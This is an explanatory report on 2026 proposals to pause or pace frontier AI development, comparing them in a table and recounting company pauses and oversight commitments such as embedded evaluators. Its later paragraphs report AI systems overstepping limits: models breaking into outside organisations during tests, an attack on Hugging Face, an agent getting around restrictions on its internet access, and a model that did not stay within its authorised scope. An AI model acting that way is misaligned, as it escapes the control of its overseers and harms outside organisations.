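| "Verified slowdown" (AI Futures Project) | The United States and China first | The climb to superintelligence | Perhaps a decade | Both sides, by verification |
| "Pace" (July 2026 letter) | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | No period | Tools still to be developed |
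| "Pace" (Amodei) | Companies in democracies, then others | The rate at which capabilities improve | No fixed period | Embedded outside evaluators |
| Musk's version | Individual companies | Public release, not research | Not stated | Not stated |
| "No brakes" (Trump) | Nobody | Nothing | – | The president |

"Pause" is the easiest commitment to check and the hardest to sign, both because a laboratory is either training a large model or not. "Pace" has attracted more powerful supporters, but nobody can break a promise to pace AI until someone specifies a speed. Amodei's evaluators could catch a company breaking its own safety rules, but without an agreed limit they couldn't tell whether it was going too fast.

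### What had happened by December 2026

The US government held back some AI development in 2026, before the July letter appeared. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it, according to Fortune (2026). Officials did this with existing powers and without using any of the new vocabulary.

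After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it recounted in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

In September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and the company announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported.

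Each of the companies' pauses followed a specific incident or test result. A company whose software has just attacked another firm has strong legal and commercial reasons to stop and find the fault, whatever campaigners call it. By late July, more than a month before Amodei's essay, Altman had said on a podcast that OpenAI had at least partly halted work so that it could deal with its models' misbehaviour, as thezvi reported. OpenAI later used the word "pause", so the word evidently did not deter the company once it had a reason to stop. OpenAI also stopped alone, which suggests that a laboratory can hold back for a few weeks despite competition, though perhaps not for a year.

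The 2023 letter had no comparable incident behind it. Comparing 2023 with 2026 can't show how much the wording contributed, because the circumstances had changed too. Amodei did name one of the incidents as a reason for changing his position, which is evidence that they mattered. In June he had argued for government power to intervene when companies deploy dangerous systems, and by September he wanted to slow all frontier AI development. But the AI Futures Project was proposing a slowdown before the attack, so the incidents probably spread the idea but did not create it.

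The embedded evaluators are the clearest result of the pacing campaign. Amodei proposed them, and Altman promptly made the same commitment in the same language. On 29 September Trump, who had said AI needed no guardrail but himself, signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, which is a modest guardrail. Evaluators and auditors make it easier to enforce a limit on speed, but neither commitment sets one. In November Amodei was still proposing principles for legislation and listing Anthropic's voluntary steps.
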